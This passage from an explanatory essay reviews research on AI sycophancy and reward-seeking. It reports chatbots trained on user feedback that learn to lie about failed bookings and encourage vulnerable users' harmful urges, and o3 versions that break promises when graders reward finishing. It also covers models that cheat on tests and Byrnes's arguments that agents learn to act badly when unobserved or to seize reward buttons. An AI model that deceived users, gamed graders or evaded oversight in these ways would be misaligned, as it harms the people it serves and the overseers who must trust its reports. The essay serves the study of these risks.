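People who say they are less willing to apologise may apologise anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection to Cheng and colleagues' work, which is partly why they measured actual choices. Cheng and colleagues' participants also wrote messages to the other person, which are somewhat closer to behaviour than answers on a scale. After critical advice, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattering advice. But Cheng and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory, and apologising in a message written for an experiment hurts a person's pride less than a real apology.

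Cheng and colleagues also took their measurements straight after a single interaction. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the effect fades once a participant has slept on it or talked to a friend, or builds up in someone who asks a chatbot about every argument with her husband.

Regular users may encounter more flattery than one-off tests suggest. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Calacci and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two weeks of context from 38 real users. Excessive agreement increased most when a model had a stored profile of the user, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its second account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

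Yang and colleagues mention a teenager's suicide, a murder-suicide and cases of reinforced delusions that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots, and the resulting lawsuits against OpenAI. These cases are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how often flattery does serious harm, or what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

### How sycophantic are the models of late 2026?

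Current models are much better than earlier ones at standing by the facts. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each result and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

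Models' praise, however, now follows the user's preferences more closely than it did in the original research. This was one of only three findings out of 50 that had become stronger. If the café owner asked one of these models about her plan, it might refuse to change its answer about the wage bill and still call the plan inspired because she obviously loved it. Giving in on the wage bill is easier to detect and train away because developers can check it against the right answer. They have no such check for whether a plan is inspired, and users enjoy hearing that it is.

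Many published measurements may also understate how much sycophancy the public sees. Researchers usually test models through an API, an interface for software developers, whereas most people use an app or website that adds its own instructions and features. Klem and Peters put the same disputes to the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and collected 57,000 responses. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic reply were more than seven times as high. DeepSeek was an exception on moral sycophancy. It told both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault 82% of the time through the API and 43% of the time on its consumer site.

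There is little sign that companies are competing to flatter people more. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that, in the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though substantial levels of bad behaviour remained. The audit also found that a model's behaviour through one API reversed completely within two months, so a measurement can become outdated even if the product's name hasn't changed.

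Sycophancy rankings also depend heavily on the test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in on facts, and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*, which compared the same models. A company could improve its ranking just by choosing which result to publish.

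## Do models trained to please people learn to manipulate them or to want approval?

A model that learns from users' reactions could learn to earn good ratings through flattery, but also in more harmful ways, such as lying about its work or giving bad advice to the users who enjoy it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this by training chatbots on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

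### What a thumbs up can teach

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Language models also played the users and gave conversations a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards replies that users liked and away from those they disliked, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until user satisfaction levelled off. They did this in four settings.

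| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To report a successful booking, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Talking to a therapist about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Asking whether to take a harmful step | Having taken the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
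| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well, apart from giving some bad advice and tending to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

In the booking setting, users rewarded a lie because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. The café owner would be in the same position if her assistant said it had checked her payroll figures even though the spreadsheet hadn't opened.

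It is less plausible that everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful urge, since many people would be glad to be talked out of it. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with vulnerable users, who gave a thumbs up for encouragement, and other users, who gave one for sound advice. Background notes on each person contained clues to which kind of user they were, such as a hint of gullibility. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else sound advice. It also learned to do this when the clues did not mention gullibility.

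Suppose that out of every 100 users, 98 reward only sound advice and 2 vulnerable users reward only encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, and one that tells the two groups apart perfectly gets 100. A less accurate chatbot still gets more than 98 if it spots both vulnerable users and wrongly encourages at most one of the others. Its developer would see satisfaction rise, and someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

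### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

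The tests were poor at detecting the problem. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as the original. General test questions are unlikely to contain the clues that trigger the harmful replies.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed many harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and went on to produce clearly harmful ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from reporting false bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. This was harder for the filter to detect, since there can be good reasons to advise someone against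 a trip.

Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would reward, so the experiments show how training on such users affects models, but not how common such users are. The researchers call the setting with the harmful step unrealistic, but they point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human annotators' judgements led models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. The flattering GPT-4o update later showed a milder version of the problem with real users.

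Manipulating a person is only one way to exploit a flawed source of reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes later experiments with four kinds of flaw, including some that let models tamper with their reward or evaluate themselves. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to.

### Competing for an audience

Customers, voters and readers also show approval by choosing one message over another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on such choices. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

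For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them and gave their reasons. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning message. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, which generally produced larger gains.

Each trained model then competed with its original version on new material. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not changed its appeal. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each message against its source for misleading claims. The paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from different training runs, so the table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run. All these runs used the audience's comments.

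| Setting | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The largest gain in approval came with the largest rise in disinformation. El and Zou correctly report a 189% increase, but about 95% of the Qwen model's posts still contained no disinformation. Populist rhetoric in campaign messages also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. The share of social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose slightly but stayed below 2%.

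The link between approval and deception was inconsistent. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading, while Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but hardly more popular. El and Zou repeated the GPT-4o checks three times with similar results, but this doesn't show how much the figures would change if they repeated the training.

The simulated audience saw only the two competing messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them, so a false claim hurt a message only if it sounded false. Real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description and leave a bad review, and real candidates have opponents who check their claims.

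Real people shared some of the simulated customers' tastes. El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches, and participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate in simulation. El and Zou ran this check only for Llama in the sales setting. The result supports the gains in approval there, but it doesn't show that participants preferred the pitches because of anything misleading.

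### Does reward become a goal?

A chatbot that encourages vulnerable users may have learned to do so as a habit that certain cues trigger, or it may work out what will get a thumbs up and then do it. When circumstances change, a chatbot with the habit will go on encouraging people, whereas one that seeks ratings may switch to an entirely new way of getting them.

To look for evidence, Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered, which they had not done during training. The chatbot almost always defended harmful replies as good for the user, although its reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Writing out its reasoning almost never led it to a better answer. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people find elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. They caution that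 a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

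In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that came before it, rather than being a prize that the program receives. Training can therefore make a program praise café plans without giving it any representation of reward. Turner also distinguishes wanting reward from much of what people call reward hacking. A model that writes code to recognise a particular test has found an unintended solution, but this alone doesn't show that it cares about its score.

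In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Some other agents choose each action by predicting how much reward it will bring, and these do aim for high predicted reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* attributes a contrary view to the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One argument for this is that a simple training method can produce a program that does its own planning. If a developer trains a program on thousands of games with different rules, the most successful program might be one that works out how each new game awards points and then plans how to get them. It would pursue points even in games it had never seen, although training had only strengthened computations that earned points in earlier games.

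Both sides can therefore accept Turner's description of what reward does during training. They disagree about whether the computations that reward strengthens include working out what will score well, and whether doing so earns more reward than just doing the task.

OpenAI found that a model near the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning reasoned elaborately about grading and oversight. Some of this reasoning was so involved that researchers could not easily tell whether the model had concluded it was being tested.

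*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" mostly for high-level internal features that lie between a model's input and its choice of words. A feature that represented "this will score well" and influenced many kinds of answer would be a motivation in this sense, whether or not the model felt any desire.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A grader is whatever assesses a model's output, such as a reward model. If it rewards exactly what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is trying to satisfy the grader or the users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) separated the two by teaching models that graders reward something different from what users want. They call behaviour "reward-seeking" if it depends on what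 the model believes the grader rewards.

In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains apparently stray data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

Prompts like this are an unreliable test because a model may suspect a trap and choose the answer that makes it look good. A model's written reasoning isn't reliable enough on its own either. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two training versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in about 31% of cases but acted to satisfy them in about 40%.

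The researchers instead gave the model the information through further training. They generated two sets of fictional documents, thousands in all, including news articles, company memos and style guides. In the first set, the grader rewards one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. In the second set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

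Suppose one copy of the model learns that graders reward style A and uses it in 80% of its programs, while another learns that users prefer style A and uses it in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative if the model followed users, and zero if the model had a fixed habit.

Teaching the model only about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that learned graders like style A might infer that users like it too. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

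Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during one run of reinforcement learning. The run focused on capabilities and the versions had no safety training, so they differed from the o3 released to the public. The researchers compared graders with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks.

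The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones against all three alternatives. The gap between two alternatives changed comparatively little when the documents set them against each other. Getting better at absorbing preferences from documents therefore does not fully explain the trend, since it should have affected every comparison. The trend was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and less certain on some other tasks.

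### When honesty depends on the grader

The researchers then replaced coding style with a more important choice. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy of the model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

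| Version of o3 | After learning that the grader rewards finishing | After learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader far more closely, whether the grader rewarded finishing tasks or honesty. It broke its promise at about the same high rate before seeing any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour a great deal. This fits a model that already expected to be rewarded for finishing. The gap between the two conditions was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model had an incentive to falsify figures in regulatory reports.

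The late version was honest only while it expected the grader to reward honesty, but a developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that it was honest in general.

To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please. Its main failure was with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards graders in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its role less well than the others.

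They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On short Python problems, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so the change went beyond a few specific tricks.

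In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a trend comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

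The results also concern graders rather than people. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, agrees that the grader that models reason about can't be equated with an actual person "who claps or frowns". In programming tasks, models sometimes search for a literal grading program. When the late version of o3 sided with the grader, it went against what its users or developers wanted. A model can therefore seek reward strongly and care little about human approval.

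### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A behaviour has to occur before training can reward it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a language model take inspiration from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. They start from how a reinforcement learning method called GRPO adjusts a model. In each batch of training, it gives a behaviour a push of

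κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average reward advantage over other attempts at the same task, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method.

If half of a model's attempts show a behaviour with an average advantage of 0.5, the push is 0.25κη. If only 1% show a behaviour with an advantage of 2, the push is 0.02κη. The push towards the common behaviour is more than twelve times as strong, although the rare one earns more reward each time. Across 318 training runs, Beam's developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its later frequency, and that including its reward advantage improved the predictions.

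Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

Reasoning about graders may start out rare, but it can be useful in many tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

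Training on more varied problems can favour reasoning about what the grader wants over tricks that each work on only one type of problem. Suppose a model solves 1,000 training problems, 100 by working out what the grader wants and 900 with such tricks. If all the problems are of the same type, training strengthens one trick 900 times and reasoning about the grader 100 times. If the problems are split evenly among 100 types, training strengthens each trick only 9 times but still strengthens reasoning about the grader 100 times.

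In this example, reasoning about the grader gets more practice than any single trick once there are more than 9 types of problem. If it solved only 10 of the 1,000 problems, it would need more than 99 types. This count ignores that successful strategies become more common during training, which would tend to widen any lead. In the fuller mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The variety required, plotted against that initial rarity on logarithmic scales, follows roughly a straight line.

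But variety helps every strategy that carries over from one task to another, including arithmetic and honestly trying to work out what the user wants. A reward-seeker has an advantage over an honest model only when graders make mistakes, such as accepting a program because it passes a faulty test. Varied training might therefore produce a generally helpful model if the graders are accurate, but it would favour one that pays attention to the graders if they are careless. The o3 results fit this account, but Højmark and colleagues studied only one run, so they can't show whether variety caused the trend.

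A model could also score well because it wants approval for its own sake, or because it wants approval only to avoid being changed by developers after a low score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, but that this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

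### Telling a goal from a habit

Suppose three assistants all praise the café plan. The first does it from habit, the second to score well with its grader, and the third because it wants the owner's approval. The assistants give identical replies, but they would react differently to new circumstances.

| New circumstances | Habit of praising | Aim of a high score | Aim of her approval |
|---|---|---|---|
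| The grader starts to penalise praise, but she still enjoys it | Praises the plan | Stops praising it | Praises the plan |
| She turns out to respect criticism, but the grader still rewards praise | Praises the plan | Praises the plan | Mentions the wages |
| Nobody will grade the reply, but she will read it | Praises the plan | Has no reason to praise it | Praises the plan |
| The assistant can secretly enter a top rating for her | Has no reason to do so | Enters the rating | Has no reason to do so |

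The first two tests are enough to distinguish the three assistants, provided the new information is unlike anything training has rewarded them for acting on. Williams and colleagues' chatbot changed its advice to suit different users, but training had rewarded it for responding to clues about those users, so it may have learned a more complicated habit rather than a desire for approval. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by using arbitrary preferences, such as a preference for single quotation marks, and reversing them between the two copies.

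An assistant that wants approval only as a means to something else would look like one that values approval itself, as long as approval remained useful. For example, it might seek good ratings to stop its developer from replacing it, and lose interest in them once the developer no longer could. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between these two motives.

The result can also depend on who is judging. Puria (2026) suggests in *Puria's Shortform* that current models tend to meet the exact criteria of automatic graders, but only partly do the same when people judge their work. A model might therefore seek a high score when it writes code, but please people in conversation only out of habit. Højmark and colleagues chose programming partly because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

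Their method could be adapted to conversations. A developer could teach one copy of a chatbot that graders reward praise and users want criticism, and teach another copy the reverse. If both copies kept praising café plans, that would suggest praise was a habit. If each copy did what its users wanted, it might be seeking their approval or trying to help them. To distinguish these, the developer could tell the copies about a user who enjoys praise but would lose her savings without a warning, and see whether they mention the wages.

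## Could an agent care about approval the way people do?

An assistant might warn the café owner about the wages, even though she enjoys praise, because it wants to deserve her good opinion. Many people have this motive. Smith called it the love of praiseworthiness in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* and distinguished it from the love of praise. "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely," he wrote, meaning that people want to be worthy of love even if nobody loves them.

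Smith, who first published the book in 1759, tested the distinction on cases in which the praise people receive doesn't match what they deserve. A woman who wears make-up gets little pleasure from compliments on her complexion. A liar who invents adventures does enjoy his listeners' admiration, but only because he sees himself as they see him and forgets that he made the stories up. People can be content with good conduct that nobody will ever hear of, and they feel ashamed of bad conduct even when they are certain it will stay secret. Smith mentions criminals who confessed although nobody suspected them. In his account, these people judge themselves as an impartial spectator would, or as their neighbours would if they were better informed.

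For a person who loves praise, s in the composite utility function U = m + ws is the approval they receive. For a person who loves praiseworthiness, s is the approval that a well-informed spectator would give. Suppose an assistant would get 4 units of approval from the owner and −3 from the spectator for praising the café plan, but 1 from the owner and 3 from the spectator for warning her. An assistant that wants praise will praise the plan, and one that wants to be praiseworthy will warn her. The second assistant also gains nothing by deceiving the owner, because the spectator would still know about the wages. But nobody can consult the spectator, so the assistant has to imagine the verdict and may get it wrong.

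Smith thought society needed people to want to deserve praise as well as to receive it, since people who wanted only praise would pretend to be virtuous and hide their vices. He thought the desire to deserve praise came partly from admiration, because we want to have the qualities we admire in others.

### The drive that Byrnes proposes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, has proposed an innate drive that could produce both of Smith's desires. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system with built-in rewards, so that pain feels bad and eating when hungry feels good. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025) describes one of these rewards, which he calls Approval Reward. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes feels good if Zoe seems pleased while thinking about him, and bad if she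 seems displeased.

The effect depends on who Zoe is. Byrnes thinks it is largest for friends and people he greatly admires. It reverses with an enemy, so annoying her becomes enjoyable. He also proposes a companion drive, Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness feel good even when the friend is not thinking about him.

Imagining Zoe's reaction also triggers Approval Reward. The feeling is weaker, but a person can produce it at any moment. Byrnes believes that most people do this thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. When somebody important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he suspects that as he reads he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

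He derives a wide range of behaviour from this. People seek credit and avoid blame, which makes them helpful but also leads them to flatter, sugar-coat bad news and pretend not to notice problems. They want status, because it is pleasant to be with people who admire them. They follow norms, but mainly the norms of people they look up to, so a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. They also feel pride, so someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a little pleasure from wearing them even when no friend is around.

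The drive for approval may even influence which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will probably think of the walk as what she really wants and the book as a bad habit. If they admire readers, she will probably see it the other way round.

The brain mechanism is a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the drive to small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would mark another person as friend or enemy. His evidence is mostly everyday behaviour, which the theory fits rather easily. For example, he explains rebels as people who follow the norms of someone else they admire, perhaps a film character. Almost any act would impress someone, so it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

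### Why would anyone start punishing?

Approval Reward can explain why Carol is honest if her friends value honesty, but it is less clear why she would punish someone else for lying. One reader of Byrnes's work asked him to imagine a group in which nobody has ever seen a person punished for breaking a norm. In such a group, Carol would have no reason to think that punishing a liar shows her own love of honesty. Neither she nor anyone else would expect approval for it, so nobody would start, although approval could keep punishment going once it was established.

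Byrnes replied with a model in two steps. In the first, punishment begins for reasons unconnected with approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. In the second step, everybody has learned from scenes like this that anger at a person usually means dislike of what she is doing. Carol admires Doris, who loves honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar in front of Doris, Doris will infer that Carol loves honesty too. Carol expects this, which makes her anger rewarding.

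The norm can then be about anything, including clothes. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the brain decides who is an enemy, and Byrnes had not worked that out. Vinitsky and colleagues' simulated agents never had to decide this, because their designers gave them extra reward for punishing as the group did. Byrnes would prefer not to build enmity into an artificial agent at all. If his reply is right, such an agent would need another reason to start punishing. It could learn from people who already punish, or oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

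Byrnes thinks human institutions depend on people's drive for approval more than on clever rules. By his rough estimate, 99% of people are willing to follow norms for their own sake and to act against those who don't. Courts and tax offices can cope with the remaining 1%, but he doubts that they could cope with a large population of capable AI systems that followed rules only when doing so benefited them.

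### Why not just reward good conduct?

A simpler way to teach a robot to follow rules would be to watch it and secretly press a reward button whenever it follows them. Byrnes expects this to teach the robot to want to be *noticed* following the rules.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable, in training, from a penalty for being caught lying. Suppose a robot has 100 chances to skip a safety check, and each skipped check saves it 1 point of effort. Its supervisor notices 90% of skipped checks and deducts 5 points for each of those. A robot that always does the check scores 0, and one that never does it scores −350. One that skips it only on the 10 occasions when the supervisor wouldn't notice scores 10. A supervisor who noticed 99% would cut that score to 1, still better than 0. The robot doesn't have to be certain that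 it is unobserved, since skipping a check raises its expected score whenever the chance of being noticed is below 20%.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Approval Reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Suppose that just thinking about skipping a check made the robot imagine its supervisor's disappointment and lose 2 points. Skipping would then lose the robot a point overall, even when nobody was watching.

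Developers could try to catch the robot with traps, situations in which it only seems to be unobserved. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the gates open and a bus is waiting, the prisoner will get on it, because he has learned which escapes fail and still wants to be free. But the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. A robot that acquires all its wants in training might be different if the traps came early enough. Byrnes says his basic argument is not airtight, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy.

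The late version of OpenAI's o3 fits his prediction fairly well. It usually kept its promise only if it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. But the experiment varied what the grader rewarded, not whether the model would be caught.

Pressing the button openly is also a problem because the robot will easily learn to want the press itself. *Reward button alignment* explains that this happens because the press is conspicuous and always comes just before the reward. The robot may eventually seize the button. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a cruder example for human feedback, in which an AI kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good ratings.

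### Alex and Hugh

People who want approval can also get it by deception, but they often don't. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes explains this with an example in which Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to hear Hugh call him honest, and is sure he could trick Hugh into saying so.

If Alex cared only about Hugh's future praise, the trick would be a good plan. But Alex has to think of the plan before he can carry it out, and while thinking of it he imagines Hugh being appalled. That feels bad immediately, so Alex drops the plan, even though the real Hugh would never have found out.

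Byrnes sees this as a human example of the remedy that Demski found in Christiano's proposal, where an agent judges each plan by what a person would think of it now. Alex judges his plans by imagining what Hugh would think of them. He does this because he finds imagining Hugh's reaction pleasant or unpleasant, whereas Christiano's Arthur has to be designed to consult its Hugh.

Hugh doesn't need to be available, or even real. Some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. The mechanism depends on what Alex believes Hugh values, so it would encourage the trick if Alex thought Hugh admired clever tricksters. Even if the imagined Hugh loves honesty, Byrnes accepts that Alex might go ahead if he had strong enough reasons, such as a debt he could not otherwise pay.

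The same mechanism could make an agent easier to correct. Unlike an agent that resists repair to protect its goal, people are usually relaxed about their goals changing as they grow older. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, because people mostly want to have whatever desires their friends and heroes would admire. If those heroes admire people who can change their minds, people take pride in being open to change.

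### How honesty could become a source of pride

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes asks what determines which qualities an agent is proud of. His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admires think highly of connoisseurs, which Byrnes calls the "person-first" route. Or he may have loved wine first, then come to admire other people who know about it, and finally taken pride in being like them, which Byrnes calls the "desire-first" route.

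With the person-first route, engineers could choose whom an AI admires, but they could not easily choose what it learns from that person's approval. Suppose Hugh praises 100 of its answers, of which 95 are honest and 5 only seem honest. Seeming honest explains his praise better than being honest does, because it fits all 100 answers. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to seem honest, and to become a status-seeker that is willing to lie.

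He therefore prefers the desire-first route. An AI that hated being confused and loved working things out might come to admire clear and truthful people, and then take pride in being clear and truthful itself. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way, and admits that the plan may appeal to him partly because it would produce an AI rather like him.

Hating confusion would not be enough to make an agent honest, because accurate beliefs are useful to any agent with a goal, including one that plans to deceive everyone else. The approach works only if private curiosity turns into pride in telling other people the truth, and Byrnes is unsure how this happens in humans. He calls the arrangement convoluted, and part of him finds it terrifying to rely on.

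### Would pride survive great power?

Byrnes sets out his main worries in the July 2026 notes as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, both of them himself.

The pessimist suspects that honesty depends on some chance of being caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out and feels ashamed. This comes to mind because discovery is at least possible. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could make plans in which discovery was practically inconceivable, and nothing would then stop it from lying.

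The optimist replies that fear of other people's reactions can't be the main motive. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident he is right, even though it annoys them. He concludes that he is protecting an image of himself as honest and correct.

This is one man's introspection, and Smith would have recognised it. It shows that pride can differ from fear of disapproval, but not that pride would last without any contact with people who might disapprove. The pessimist points out that people often become unstable or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view remained fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore, though Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was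 not absolute.

Feelings can outlast the beliefs that justify them, at least for a while. Byrnes gives the example of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the anxiety. Shame about a lie that nobody could discover might persist in the same way. But somebody who sat on the box every day would probably get used to it, and an AI that kept telling such lies might get used to lying.

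A superintelligence that did want real people's approval, and cared about status as people do, would also be dangerous. It could brainwash everyone into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human now can. The optimist answers that Approval Reward also produces pride, which doesn't depend on making anyone feel anything, but he agrees that it produces the desire for status too. An agent could take some pride in its honesty and still manipulate people if that would win it a large enough audience.

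Byrnes's own conclusion is that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in certain kinds of agent, and not automatically.

### Caring about the wrong things

An agent also has to direct these feelings at the right beings. People sympathise readily with their families and not at all with bacteria, and they differ over flies and bees. An AI could be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria, or it could spend resources trying to make teddy bears happy.

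Better recognition would solve only part of the problem. People partly choose whom to sympathise with, because sympathising with someone who is suffering hurts and looking away is often more comfortable. An AI with the same drives would also be tempted to look away. Byrnes suggests using existing software that detects faces and speech to direct the AI's attention to people. He would tune the AI to care about humans specifically, and rely on humans to want animals treated well.

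His last worry is the balance between Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. An agent with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that pride and respect for other people's wishes would prevent this. The pessimist fears that the agent would eventually maximise pleasure anyway, because even if it also wanted to follow society's norms, it could gradually shift those norms until they permitted the heroin.

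The optimist says that an agent with foresight would notice the drift, and that its pride would give it a reason to stop. The pessimist objects that Byrnes praises pride for not being about outcomes and then relies on it to protect the future. Byrnes answers that an agent can see itself as something that both treats people well now and helps bring about a good future. The pessimist points out that these two aims will sometimes conflict, and nothing guarantees that the agent will give the future enough weight.

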